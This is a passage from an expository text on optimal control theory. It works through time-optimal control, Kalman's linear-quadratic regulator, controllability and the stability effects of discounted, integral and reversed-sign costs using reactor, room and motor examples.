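If the mass starts at rest at distance 1, full force toward the target for one second brings it halfway, moving at speed 1. Full force the other way for another second stops it exactly at the target. The costates are $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 1 - t$, which changes sign at $t = 1$, when the force reverses. No trip can be faster. If a trip lasts $T$ seconds, the speed at time $t$ can't exceed $t$, because the mass starts from rest, or $T-t$, because it has to stop. It can therefore cover a distance of at most $T^2/4$, so a distance of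 1 takes at least 2 seconds.

For other starting states the designer needs to know when to switch. A mass moving toward the target at velocity $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop under full braking. On a graph of velocity against position, the states with exactly this distance left form two half-parabolas that meet at the origin. One is at the lower right, for a mass to the right of the target and moving left, and the other is at the upper left, for a mass to the left and moving right. The online course notes *Time-optimal control* give this switching curve as $y = -\tfrac12 v|v|$, where $y$ is the position. The force should push left above the curve and right below it, and on the curve it should brake the mass until it stops.

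This rule is a control law, so it corrects for disturbances as the rule for the room did. If a knock at the start sends the mass away from the target at speed 0.5, the force switches after 1.56 seconds instead of 1, and the mass stops at the target after 2.62 seconds.

### Best motions without a control law

The designer got a control law here because every best path ends on one of two braking curves, so all the paths can be drawn on one sheet of paper. The principle gives the control through the costate, which depends on the starting state, so after a disturbance the designer has to solve the two-ended problem again. Kalman wrote in 1961 that solving the equations for $x$ and $p$ gives the optimal motions, but the optimal control law requires the value function. He added that the designer still has to show that a motion found this way is optimal. Lewis (2006), in *The Maximum Principle of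 Pontryagin in control and in optimal control*, likewise says that the principle narrows down the possible solutions but does not solve the problem.

The value function has its own difficulty, which the moving mass also illustrates. At speed 1 toward the target and distance 0.5, the mass is on the switching curve and needs 1 second to stop at the target. At distance 0.51 it needs 1.01 seconds. At 0.49 it can't stop in time, so it overshoots, comes back and takes 1.2 seconds. The value function has a sharp edge along the curve, where the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation doesn't hold because the slope in it doesn't exist there. Kalman handled the same trouble in Bushaw's problem by building the value function piece by piece. Pontryagin's group could prove the principle without assuming that the value function was smooth, but then the costate isn't always the value function's slope. In the two-second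 trip, $p_1$ stays at 1 during braking, although the extra time per unit of extra distance has risen to 2 halfway through braking.

The two methods compare as follows for a plant that changes continuously.

| | Value function | Maximum principle |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer solves | One equation over all states | Two differential equations for each state variable, along one path |
| Smoothness needed | The value function, as well as the plant and the cost | The plant and the cost, as the state varies |
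| Result | A control law | A control schedule for one starting state |
| What a solution shows | The control is optimal | The control may be optimal |

According to an editorial note to Gamkrelidze's account, which relies on Samara State Aerospace University, the maximum principle played no part in launching the first two Sputniks but later helped bring cosmonauts down safely. A schedule is often enough when the starting state is known and the flight happens once, but a regulator has to run for years and recover from disturbances that nobody can list in advance.

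### What least time leaves out

Least time is also a poor goal for most regulators, even when the designer has the full control law. It counts each second equally, whether the mass is far from the target or almost there. For the simplified room with limited heating and cooling, the fastest rule is full heating below the setpoint and full cooling above it, however small the error. In a simulation of the moving mass in *Time-optimal control*, the force switched once at about 2.2 seconds, as the theory predicts, then began switching rapidly between its limits as the mass neared the target. Small numerical errors kept putting the state on the wrong side of the switching curve, and the rule has no setting between full force in one direction and full force in the other.

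Under the same goal, a good regulator counts as a failure. A linear regulator with damping ratio 1 that starts with the same force of 1 brings the mass within 0.01 of the target in 6.6 seconds, but in theory the mass never reaches it exactly, so the regulator's time is infinite.

The least-time problem does not penalize the use of force, so it has no solution unless the force is limited. With a maximum force of $F$, the least time is $2/\sqrt{F}$ seconds, and raising the limit always shortens it. Lewis sets the general result for linear plants as an exercise. Kalman listed the regulator as a separate problem, which is to return the plant to equilibrium while minimizing an integral over the whole motion. He wanted that integral to depend on the control as well, because otherwise there may be no optimal control.

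## How does a quadratic cost produce a regulator?

Kalman replaced the limit on the control with a quadratic penalty on its use. The penalty discourages large inputs without forbidding them, so the cost stays smooth and ordinary calculus can find the minimum. In his 1961 paper on the calculus of variations, he solved the regulator problem completely for linear plants with a cost quadratic in the state and the control. Engineers call the resulting control law the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR.

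### A reactor that heats itself

Take a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off more heat the hotter it runs. Let $x$ be the temperature error in degrees and $u$ the rate of heating or cooling, and suppose that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u,$$

with time in minutes. If nobody controls it, an error of 1 degree grows to 2.7 degrees in one minute and to about 150 in five. Let the cost per minute be $3x^2 + u^2$.

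Kalman assumed that the value function is quadratic and then checked that it satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. For the reactor, this means trying $V = Px^2$, where $P$ depends only on the time left, $T$. The slope of $V$ is $2Px$, so the equation becomes

$$\frac{dP}{dT}\,x^2 = \min_u \left[\, 3x^2 + u^2 + 2Px\,(x+u) \,\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = -Px$. After substitution, every term is a multiple of $x^2$, which cancels and leaves

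$$\frac{dP}{dT} = 3 + 2P - P^2.$$

This is the Riccati equation for the reactor. The 3 is the cost of the present error, $2P$ comes from the reactor's tendency to magnify errors, and $-P^2$ is the reduction in cost from control. The guess has turned an equation over all states into an equation for one number, which a designer can solve by hand. In this example, $P$ is also the gain.

| Minutes left | $P$, also the best gain |
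|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 3.00 |

In about the last quarter of a minute the gain is below 1 and the best controller lets the error grow, since the run will end before a correction can pay for itself. With a long time to go, $P$ settles where $3 + 2P - P^2 = 0$. The solutions are 3 and −1, and the total cost can't be negative, so $P = 3$. The control law is $u = -3x$, and the error then obeys

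$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - 3x = -2x.$$

It falls to about 14 per cent of its starting value in a minute.

If the designer raises the weight on $x^2$ from 3 to 8, the equation becomes $8 + 2P - P^2 = 0$. Its positive solution is $P = 4$, so the gain rises to 4 and the error obeys $dx/dt = -3x$. The next table gives the total cost of several fixed gains under both weights, as a multiple of the squared starting error.

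| Gain | Error after one minute | Cost with weight 3 | Cost with weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 61% | 5.25 | 10.25 |
| 2 | 37% | 3.50 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 14% | 3.00 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 5% | 3.17 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 2% | 3.50 | 4.13 |

At a gain of 1 or less, the error never dies away and the cost is infinite. The optimal gain depends on the two weights only through their ratio. Multiplying both by ten makes the value function ten times as large but leaves the control law unchanged.

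The table compares only proportional regulators, and a more elaborate controller might conceivably do better. Kalman ruled this out with an idea that he credited to Carathéodory, which is to rewrite the cost so that its lowest possible value at every moment is zero. For the reactor with weight 3,

$$3x^2 + u^2 = (u + 3x)^2 - \frac{d}{dt}\left(3x^2\right).$$

Substituting $x+u$ for $dx/dt$ confirms this. If the error dies away, the last term adds up to 3 times the squared starting error, so the cost depends on the control only through the square $(u+3x)^2$, which is zero exactly when $u = -3x$. If the error doesn't die away, the cost is infinite. So no other controller can do better, whether it follows a schedule or a nonlinear rule.

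### Several state variables

The same steps work when the plant has many state variables and several controls. Then $x$ and $u$ are lists of numbers, and matrices, which are tables of coefficients, take the place of the single coefficients:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Fx + Gu, \qquad \text{cost rate} = x'Qx + u'Ru.$$

$F$ describes how the plant moves by itself and $G$ how the controls act on it. $Q$ and $R$ hold the weights on the state and the controls, and the prime turns rows into columns. The value function is $x'Px$, where $P$ is now a matrix, and

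$$u = -R^{-1}G'P\,x, \qquad \frac{dP}{dT} = Q + PF + F'P - PGR^{-1}G'P.$$

For the reactor $F$, $G$ and $R$ are all 1 and $Q$ is 3, which gives back the earlier equation.

This removes the curse of dimensionality for linear plants with quadratic costs. For an aircraft with six state variables, Bellman's table had $10^{12}$ entries, while $P$ contains only 21 different numbers because it is symmetric. However, an aircraft obeys linear equations only approximately, for small departures from steady flight.

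When a plant has several inputs, minimizing a cost also determines which stabilizing control law to use. Kwakernaak and Sivan, in the textbook chapter *Optimal Linear State Feedback Control Systems*, give three control laws for a stirred tank with two inputs. One uses only the first input, another only the second, and the third uses both. All three give the same closed-loop characteristic values, which set how fast the plant's natural motions die away, yet the tank responds to the same disturbance in markedly different ways. A designer who specifies only decay rates has no basis for choosing among them.

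Kalman was not the first to reach these equations. *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017) notes that Kalman himself traced the problem back to Wiener and Hall, in about 1943. The older solutions described signals by their frequencies and did not lead easily to efficient computation, especially for plants with several inputs and outputs. Kalman had worked on the state-based version since 1958, when he and R. W. Koepcke used Bellman's recursion on plants that a controller adjusts at regular intervals. Bernhard and Deschamps did not find this treatment completely satisfactory. Kalman also cited Merriam's *A class of optimum control systems* (1959), which already contained the correct Riccati equation for a plant with a single control and a run of fixed length, although in a form that is hard to recognize.

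In the Soviet Union, A. M. Letov wrote a series of papers on a linear plant with a quadratic cost, and he kept the limit on the control. Johnson and Wonham (1965) started from his problem. The limit makes the problem harder because the value function loses its simple form wherever the control reaches the limit.

Older frequency methods already covered regulators that run indefinitely. Kalman added a theorem on when such a regulator has a finite total cost and when its control law keeps the plant stable.

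### When a solution exists

The Riccati equation doesn't obviously have a solution throughout even a run of fixed length, because the solution of an equation containing $P^2$ can go to infinity in a finite time. Kalman ruled this out by comparing the best control with no control. If the reactor is left alone for one minute, the cost is about 9.6 times the squared starting error. The best control can't have a higher cost than that, so $P$ stays finite. The comparison doesn't help with an unlimited run, because the cost of doing nothing passes 33,000 times the squared starting error within five minutes and keeps growing.

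For an unlimited run, Kalman needed a new concept, controllability, which he presented in Moscow in 1960 in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. A state is controllable if some control signal brings the plant from that state to equilibrium in finite time. A plant is completely controllable if all its states are controllable.

The idea came out of a discussion in 1954, when engineers observed that a controller acting at regular intervals can usually bring an error to exactly zero in a few steps. Nobody could prove when this worked until Kalman applied the state method to the problem in 1957, and he eventually turned the result into a definition.

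To see how a plant can fail to be controllable, connect two identical reactors to one heating and cooling line, so that

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1 + u, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_2 + u.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other removes $u$. The difference between the two temperatures therefore grows by a factor of 2.7 every minute, whatever the operator does. The operator can hold the average at the setpoint while one reactor overheats and the other goes cold.

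Kalman gave the example of a pair of identical units whose errors die away. An engineer who measured only the sum of their outputs would see a factor cancel in the equation relating output to input and treat the pair as one unit. Kalman warned that the elegance of the usual diagram methods often hid such cancellations.

A single line can bring both reactors to their setpoints if their errors grow at different rates and the operator heats and cools at the right times. With one control, $G$ has a single column, $d$. If there are $n$ state variables, the plant is completely controllable exactly when the $n$ lists $d, Fd, \ldots, F^{n-1}d$ are independent, meaning no list is a weighted sum of the others. The first list is the control's direct effect on the state, and the later ones are the effects that the plant passes on. A force on a mass directly changes only its velocity, but the velocity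 changes the position, so the mass is controllable. Pontryagin had used the same condition, but Kalman thought it appeared in Pontryagin's work as a technical requirement with no intuitive reason behind it.

The Moscow paper's existence and uniqueness theorem for optimal regulators concerns a linear plant with one control, which the controller sets at regular intervals. The cost is a sum over all later readings,

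$$V(x) = \mu\,q(x_1) + \mu^2 q(x_2) + \mu^3 q(x_3) + \cdots,$$

where $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the states at successive readings and $q$ is a quadratic charge that is positive for every state except equilibrium. The number $\mu$ sets how much each reading counts compared with the one before. Kalman left out the charge for control in this version and listed it among the easy extensions. He proved that the problem has a solution for every positive $\mu$ if and only if the plant is completely controllable. The control law is then unique, linear and stationary, which means that it does not change with time.

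Controllability is enough because some control brings any state of a completely controllable plant to equilibrium in a finite number of steps and keeps it there, so the total cost is finite. The lowest cost over $N$ steps can't exceed that total, however large $N$ is, and it can't fall as $N$ grows, because extra steps can only add to it. It therefore converges to a limit, which gives the value function for the unlimited run. For the reactor, a gain of 2 gives a total cost of 3.5 times the squared starting error, so $P$ can't exceed 3.5, and it rises to 3 as $N$ grows.

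The "only if" half depends on the words "for every positive $\mu$". Suppose two rooms share one heater, and the difference between their temperatures shrinks to 37 per cent of its value each hour. The heater can't affect this difference, but the square of the difference shrinks to 13.5 per cent each hour, so with $\mu = 1$ the total cost is finite and a best control law exists. The sum becomes infinite only if each hour counts more than about 7.4 times as much as the hour before. A designer therefore doesn't need complete controllability for ordinary costs. Bernhard and Deschamps state the modern condition, that it is enough for some linear control law to stabilize the plant, which means that whatever the control can't affect must die away by itself.

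### The value function as a proof of stability

A control law with the lowest cost is of no use to an engineer if the plant runs away under it. Kalman's theorem covers this too, when $\mu$ is at least 1, so that later errors count at least as much as earlier ones. From the definition of the cost,

$$V(x) = \mu\left[\,q(x_1) + V(x_1)\,\right].$$

If $\mu \ge 1$, then $V(x_1)$ is at most $V(x) - q(x_1)$, so the value falls at every step by at least the charge for the state just reached, and stops falling only at equilibrium. Such a function is called a Liapunov function, after the Russian mathematician who used them to prove stability without solving the equations of motion. Mechanical energy serves the same purpose for a pendulum with friction. Finding a Liapunov function usually takes ingenuity, but here the optimization supplies one. If $\mu$ is below 1, and so is a discount factor, dividing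 by it can make $V(x_1)$ larger than $V(x)$, and the proof fails.

In the reactor, the value function is $V = 3x^2$. Along $dx/dt = -2x$, it falls at the rate $12x^2$. The running cost is $3x^2 + (3x)^2 = 12x^2$, so the value falls at exactly the rate at which cost accumulates.

The argument requires the cost to penalize every departure from equilibrium. Suppose it penalizes the reactor's heating and cooling but not its temperature. The optimal control is then to do nothing, and the reactor runs away at zero cost. The Riccati equation becomes $2P - P^2 = 0$, with solutions 0 and 2, and doing nothing corresponds to 0. With even a tiny positive weight on the temperature, the optimal gain is just above 2 and the reactor is stable.

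Kalman warned of a less obvious case, in which the cost contains only one combination of the state variables. Take a unit mass on a frictionless track and a controller that sets the force once a second. The cost includes the squared position at each reading but not the velocity. If the mass starts at rest at distance 1, a force of −2 brings it to the target in one second with a velocity of −2. A force of +4 returns it to the target a second later with a velocity of +2, and a force of −4 then repeats this in the other direction. The error is zero at every reading after the start, so no controller has a lower cost. But the mass never comes to rest, and it swings half a unit away from the target between readings. If the controller sets the rate at which the force changes instead of the force, minimizing the same cost makes these swings grow by a factor of about 3.7 each second.

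Kalman wrote that similar cases were much harder to find in continuous time, although the reactor with no weight on temperature is an extreme one. When he gave the Moscow paper, he did not yet have the exact condition on the cost that guarantees stability. Bernhard and Deschamps give the condition from his longer paper on the regulator, presented in Mexico City in 1959. There the cost penalizes the control and certain outputs of the plant. The regulator is stable if the plant is completely controllable and also completely observable through those outputs, meaning that with the control off, only the equilibrium state keeps them all at zero. The reactor with no weight on temperature does not meet this condition, because its temperature can rise without adding to the cost.

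### Why the answer is a feedback law

The regulator problem, as stated, does not require feedback. As with the room, a schedule would have the same cost if the starting error and the model were exact. For the reactor, the schedule is $u = -3x_0 e^{-2t}$, where $x_0$ is the starting error. But the reactor amplifies errors, so if the initial thermometer reading is off by a hundredth of a degree, the temperature under the schedule is off by 1.5 degrees after five minutes and by 220 after ten.

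Kalman nevertheless claimed in the Moscow paper that feedback is "forced on us". He was discussing a least-time problem in which the controller acts at regular intervals and the control can be arbitrarily large. He proved that a completely controllable plant with $n$ state variables can reach equilibrium from any state in at most $n$ steps. For a state that needs $m$ steps, exactly one value of the control leads to a state that needs $m-1$. Since this value depends on the present state, the controller has to read the state at every step.

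For the mass with one force setting per second, the rule sets the force to minus the position minus 1.5 times the velocity. From rest at distance 1, this gives −1 in the first second and +1 in the next, after which the mass is at rest at the target. Someone who knew the starting point could have chosen these forces in advance, but feedback is necessary if a single rule must work for every state, including those the plant reaches after a disturbance. Kalman asked for a solution from every state without assuming feedback, but that requirement is most of what feedback means.

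Dynamic programming leads to the same kind of rule when the cost is quadratic, because its recursion finds the best control for each state. In an unlimited run with a plant that doesn't change, the problem differs from one reading to the next only in the state, so the best control depends on the state and not the time. The law is linear because minimizing a quadratic expression means solving a linear equation for $u$. Kalman pointed out that he had not assumed linearity either. He wrote that other costs add nothing new to the theory, but that the optimal law is then almost always nonlinear and may be completely impractical to calculate.

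The rule uses every state variable, including any the machine can't measure directly. Kalman's filter, developed in the same period, estimates these from noisy measurements.

### What the machine does

The optimization takes place before the regulator runs. The designer chooses the weights, solves the Riccati equation for $P$, usually on a computer, and then works out the gain. In an abstract for the Moscow paper, Kalman described this procedure as "well adapted to digital computation". The reactor's controller then reads the temperature error and multiplies it by −3. A controller for a plant with six state variables and one control does six multiplications and adds the results. The reactor's controller stores the gain but not the weights 3 and 1, and it does not evaluate the cost or compare possible actions.

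Strictly, the best gain for a run of fixed length changes with time. Kwakernaak and Sivan calculated it for an electric motor holding its speed during a one-second run, and found that in most cases it stays constant until shortly before the end. They preferred a constant gain because a varying one is complicated and costly to build.

The same motor shows how a designer chooses the weights. In this example, the speed error shrinks at a rate of half its current size per second without control, and each volt changes the speed by 150 radians per second every second. The cost is the squared speed error plus a weight times the squared voltage. The table gives the constant gain that minimizes this cost over a long run.

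| Weight on squared voltage | Gain, volts per rad/s | Voltage for an error of 100 rad/s | Time for the error to fall to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.097 | 9.7 | 0.07 s |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 2.8 | 0.21 s |
| 10,000 | 0.0072 | 0.72 | 0.63 s |

Kwakernaak and Sivan supposed that errors usually stay within 100 radians per second and that the voltage should not go above 3 volts. After trying several values, they settled on a weight of about 1,000. The voltage limit thus guided the choice of weight, but the law does not enforce it. After an error of 200 radians per second, the law would set the voltage to 5.7 volts.

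The gain has already been calculated, so it doesn't adjust if the plant changes. Suppose the reactor's chemistry shifts and its error now obeys $dx/dt = 2x + u$. With the old gain of 3, the error still dies away, but at half the original speed, and the cost is 6 times the squared starting error. Solving the Riccati equation again would give a gain of 4.65 and a cost of 4.65 times the squared starting error. If the equation instead becomes $dx/dt = 3x + u$, the old gain only cancels the growth, so the error never shrinks.

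In the discussion of Kalman's paper in Moscow, the British engineer J. Bray said that for plants with 40 to 100 state variables, the hard part was finding the coefficients by experimenting on the plant, and that the rest was computation engineers could do without disturbing the plant. Kalman agreed that the problem deserved serious attention and added that the accepted formulation of control theory did not meet practical requirements.

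## Does a cost-minimizing regulator still hold its setpoint?

In Kalman's regulator problem, the plant starts with an error and nothing disturbs it afterwards, so the control with the lowest cost normally brings the error to zero. With a lasting disturbance, a moving setpoint or a slightly different cost, the optimal controller may let the plant settle away from the setpoint or diverge.

### A lasting disturbance

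Take a room that returns to its setpoint by itself in mild weather. Its temperature error $x$ obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u + d,$$

where $u$ is the heating in degrees per hour and $d$ is the effect of the weather. On a cold day $d = -4$, and the unheated room settles 4 degrees below its setpoint. Let the cost per hour be $x^2 + \rho u^2$, where $\rho$ is the weight on heating. No controller can make both terms zero, so the total over an endless run is infinite under every control law. The designer can minimize the average cost per hour instead.

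Over a long run the average error equals the average heating plus $d$, because otherwise the temperature would keep drifting. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so varying the heating can't beat holding it constant. That leaves only $x^2 + \rho(x-d)^2$ to minimize, and the best error is

$$x = \frac{\rho d}{1+\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 1$, the optimal room stays 2 degrees too cold for as long as the cold weather lasts. Its average cost is 8, compared with 16 for either holding the setpoint exactly or leaving the heater off. A smaller weight on heating reduces the steady error to 0.36 degrees at $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.04 at $\rho = 0.01$, but only a weight of zero removes it. If the designer ignores the weather and solves the Riccati equation with $d = 0$, the gain is 0.41 and the room settles 2.8 degrees too cold.

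One remedy is to penalize only the difference between the heating and the amount that holds the setpoint. In the cold room that amount is 4 degrees an hour, and the cost $x^2 + \rho(u-4)^2$ is zero when the heater holds the room at its setpoint. Kwakernaak and Sivan use this method for the electric motor in *Optimal Linear State Feedback Control Systems*. The motor needs a third of a volt to hold a speed of 100 radians per second, so they penalize departures from that voltage. Penalizing the whole voltage would have made the best long-run speed 98.9 radians per second with a weight $\rho$ of 1,000, and 90 with a weight of 10,000.

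The designer has to know the holding voltage in advance. If the motor's drag rises by a fifth, a holding voltage of a third of a volt is too low, and the regulator with weight 1,000 settles about 2 radians per second below the setpoint.

### Integral action

A second remedy doesn't require the designer to know the disturbance. It penalizes changes in heating rather than heating itself, so the cost rate is $x^2 + w^2$, where $w = du/dt$. Constant heating then adds nothing to the cost, however much the room needs.

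The present heating now belongs to the state. Writing $v = u + d$ turns the problem into

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = w,$$

with no disturbance left in it. This is an ordinary LQR problem with two state variables, and its solution is $w = -0.27x - 0.73v$. The controller can't read $v$, which contains the unknown $d$, but the first equation shows that $v$ equals $x + dx/dt$. Substituting this gives $w = -x - 0.73\,dx/dt$, and adding up the changes over time gives

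$$u = -0.73\,x - \int x\,dt.$$

The first term is a proportional regulator. The second is integral action, a correction that keeps changing as long as any error remains. If the cold weather arrives while the room is at its setpoint, the temperature falls to 1.6 degrees below it after about an hour. Four hours after the weather changed, the room is 0.2 degrees too cold, and the heating is approaching the 4 degrees an hour that the weather requires. The total cost is 11.7 however long the run lasts.

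Kwakernaak and Sivan get integral action from a different cost function. They treat the accumulated error as an extra state variable and penalize it along with the error and the control. In their example, a constant torque of 10 newton metres on the shaft of a positioning motor moves the shaft by at most 0.004 radians, and the error then returns to zero.

They also point out that a designer can choose the gains "by any other method", as long as the plant is stable with the accumulated error included. In a stable linear plant under a constant disturbance, every state variable settles to a constant. That includes the accumulated error, so the error itself must go to zero. Minimizing a cost therefore helps to choose good gains, but the regulator holds its setpoint because it integrates the error and is stable. The method generally needs at least as many controls as quantities to hold, so one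 heater can't keep two rooms at two arbitrary setpoints, whatever cost function the designer uses.

### Discounting later errors

A discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below one that the designer applies to a cost once for each step it lies in the future. With $\gamma = 0.2$, a cost ten steps from now counts for about a ten-millionth of the same cost today. *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons for discounting. Economists discount because they value consumption now more than later, and discounting can make computation easier because a computer may be able to ignore the distant future.

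Consider a plant that doubles its error at every step, $x' = 2x + u$, with cost $x^2 + u^2$. If the value function is $Px^2$, Bellman's recursion becomes

$$Px^2 = \min_u \left[\, x^2 + u^2 + \gamma P(2x+u)^2 \,\right].$$

Minimizing over $u$ gives a gain of $2\gamma P/(1+\gamma P)$, and $P$ is the positive solution of

$$\gamma P^2 + (1-5\gamma)P - 1 = 0.$$

The closed loop multiplies the error by $2/(1+\gamma P)$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the linear term in the quadratic equation for $P$ is zero, so $P = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ and the error grows by a factor of 1.38 per step.

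| Discount factor | Best gain | Error multiplies each step by | Error after 10 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.00007 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 0.42 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.38 | 25 |

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) uses the same example and also reports that the regulator is stable only if the discount factor is above one third. This threshold depends on the weights in the cost. Raising the weight on the squared error from 1 to 8 lowers the threshold to one tenth.

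The runaway regulator is optimal. The error grows by a factor of 1.38 per step, so its square grows by a factor of 1.91, but the discount multiplies the cost by a further 0.2 at each step. Each step therefore adds only 38 per cent as much to the total as the one before, and the total is finite. A gain of 1.1 would shrink the error by a tenth at each step, but its total cost is 2.64 times the squared starting error, 18 per cent above the minimum.

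Gaitsgory and colleagues explain the instability by rescaling the problem. A discounted problem has the same solution as an undiscounted one with both plant coefficients multiplied by $\sqrt\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.2$ the rescaled plant is $x' = 0.89x + 0.45u$, whose errors die away without any control. The optimal law stabilizes this rescaled plant, which guarantees only that the real error grows by a factor of less than $1/\sqrt{0.2} = 2.24$ per step.

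Comparing the discounted total cost with the present cost gives a test for stability. If the cost stayed at its present value forever, the discounted total would be $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that value. If the total from every state is below this limit by some fixed margin, later costs must on the whole be smaller than the present one, and the plant settles. For the doubling plant at $\gamma = 0.5$, the total is 1.35 times the present cost and the limit is 2, so the plant is stable. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the total is 1.62 times the present cost, which exceeds the limit of 1.25, so the plant fails the test.

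Kalman's proof of stability relied on the value function falling at every step, but a regulator can be stable without this. In an example with two state variables, Gaitsgory and colleagues found that the value function no longer falls at every step once the discount factor drops below about 0.334, but the plant stays stable down to about 0.311. Losing the proof is therefore a warning, but it doesn't show that the plant is unstable.

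Lowering the discount factor can sometimes restore stability. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) describes a plant with two state variables that is unstable under the optimal law for discount factors from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable below and above that range. Without control, this plant's errors eventually shrink by 3 per cent a step, so within the unstable range the optimal regulator destabilizes a plant that would have settled by itself. At lower factors the regulator does almost nothing, so the plant settles.

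The usual remedy is to raise the discount factor until it is close to one. *Stability of infinite-horizon optimal control with discounted cost* supports this for nonlinear plants, but guarantees only that a suitable discount factor brings the plant from any chosen bounded region to near the setpoint. De Brusse and colleagues reply that the problem may specify the factor, or that a low factor may let a learning method work with less data. For those cases they design stable control laws whose cost is only slightly above the optimum.

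### A moving setpoint

In Moscow, Kalman wrote that the control generally depends on the state and on all present and future desired states. If the setpoint is constant, the designer knows those desired states in advance. Kalman assumed for simplicity that the desired state is always zero, then in 1961 solved the problem with a moving target and known disturbances.

For the simplified room with continuous heating, let $x$ now be the temperature itself and $r$ the setpoint. With $dx/dt = u$ and a cost rate of $(x-r)^2 + u^2$, the optimal law over a long run is

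$$u(t) = z(t) - x(t), \qquad z(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-s}\, r(t+s)\,ds.$$

The controller steers toward $z$, a weighted average of all future setpoints in which the nearer ones count more. If the setpoint $r$ never changes, $z$ equals $r$ and the control law is the ordinary proportional regulator.

Suppose the setpoint is 18°C until seven in the morning and 22°C afterwards. The optimal controller starts heating before the change, so the room is at 18.7°C at six, 20°C at seven and 21.3°C at eight. Just before seven the room is almost 2 degrees above its setpoint, because heating early lowers the total cost, which is 8. The best controller that receives the new setpoint only at seven has a total cost of 16, and its room is still at 20.5°C at eight.

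Foresight also removes the lag behind a steadily moving setpoint. If the setpoint rises by 1 degree an hour forever, the law with $z$ keeps the room exactly at the setpoint, while the proportional regulator with the same gain trails by 1 degree.

Kalman called his law "unrealizable" because the designer has to compute $z$ backwards from the end of the run, which requires knowing the whole course of the target and the disturbances in advance. A heating timer could use the law because it stores its own schedule, but a gun crew tracking an aircraft couldn't, because the crew doesn't know what the pilot will do next.

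The designer can replace the unknown future with a statistical model of it. Kwakernaak and Sivan did this for the motor, with a target speed that varies randomly around its average, typically by 30 radians per second, and changes over about a second. The feedback gain is the same as for a fixed setpoint, because only the response to the target depends on the model. With the weight of 1,000 that suited the fixed setpoint, the typical tracking error is 13.4 radians per second. They thought this control was not very good and suggested a much smaller weight.

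Their law also steers the motor short of the target. If the target stayed 30 radians per second above its average, the motor would settle about 24.5 above that average, or 82 per cent of the way. Under the model, the target tends to drift back to its average, so following it all the way would waste voltage. The law is optimal for the assumed statistics, but it wouldn't hold the motor at a target that stayed away from its average.

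### The sign reversed

The costs so far increase with distance from the setpoint. Suppose instead that the simplified room, $dx/dt = u$, has a cost rate of $u^2 - x^2$. Heating and cooling still add to the cost, but distance from the setpoint now reduces it.

Trying $V = Px^2$ as before gives

$$\frac{dP}{dT} = -1 - P^2, \qquad P = -\tan T,$$

where $T$ is the time left. With 1 hour left the lowest cost is $-1.56x^2$, with 1.5 hours it is $-14.1x^2$, and with 1.57 hours it is about $-1{,}256x^2$. At $T = \pi/2$, just after that, it reaches minus infinity.

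On longer runs, the controller can lower its total cost by leaving the setpoint even when it starts there. Suppose it starts at the setpoint with 2 hours to go and moves the temperature along a quarter of a sine wave to a final error of $a$ degrees. The heating adds $0.62a^2$ to the cost and the credit for distance from the setpoint subtracts $a^2$, so the total is $-0.38a^2$. Doubling $a$ makes the total four times as negative, and nothing limits $a$, so no plan minimizes the cost.

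The equations of the maximum principle still have a solution here. In that solution, a room that starts 1 degree too warm with 2 hours to go cools past the setpoint and ends 2.4 degrees too cold. The cost is $+2.19$, whereas leaving the heater off costs $-2$. Kalman warned that such a path can stop minimizing the cost after a certain time.

His comparison of the best control with no control gives only an upper bound on the cost. The ordinary regulator's cost is also bounded below by zero, because no term can be negative, but with the sign reversed the cost has no lower bound.

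### What kind of cost describes a regulator

A cost can have a finite minimum and still not describe regulation. A strong enough discount gives even the reversed problem a finite minimum. If the designer multiplies the cost rate $u^2 - x^2$ by $e^{-2.5t}$, the lowest total is $-0.5x^2$ and the optimal law is $u = 0.5x$. This law drives the room away from the setpoint, and after ten hours the error is about 148 times its initial size.

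Limiting the heater also makes the minimum finite without creating a setpoint. Suppose the heater can change the temperature by at most 1 degree an hour. Starting from the setpoint, the best plan ends about 10 degrees away after a 10-hour run and about 20 degrees away after a 20-hour run. The final temperature depends on the length of the run and the strength of the heater.

Gaitsgory and colleagues state the conditions that rule this out. The setpoint must be an equilibrium, meaning that some constant control holds the plant there. The cost must also grow with distance from the setpoint, whatever the control. A typical choice is the squared distance from the setpoint plus a penalty on the control's distance from its holding value. This cost is never negative, and it is zero only when the plant is at its setpoint and the control is at its holding value. The cold room with $\rho = 1$ and a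 penalty on all heating fails this condition, because its cost is lowest at $x = 0$ with no heating, a combination that the weather makes impossible to maintain.

Even with a suitable cost, the regulator needs a discount factor high enough for the plant and the weights. The weights also determine how fast it returns to the setpoint and how much effort it uses. But once the plant is at its setpoint, no action can lower the cost any further. Under an open-ended cost such as $u^2 - x^2$, a temperature further from the setpoint is always better, so with a more powerful heater or a longer run, the optimal control moves the room further away.

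## Does every regulator minimize some cost?

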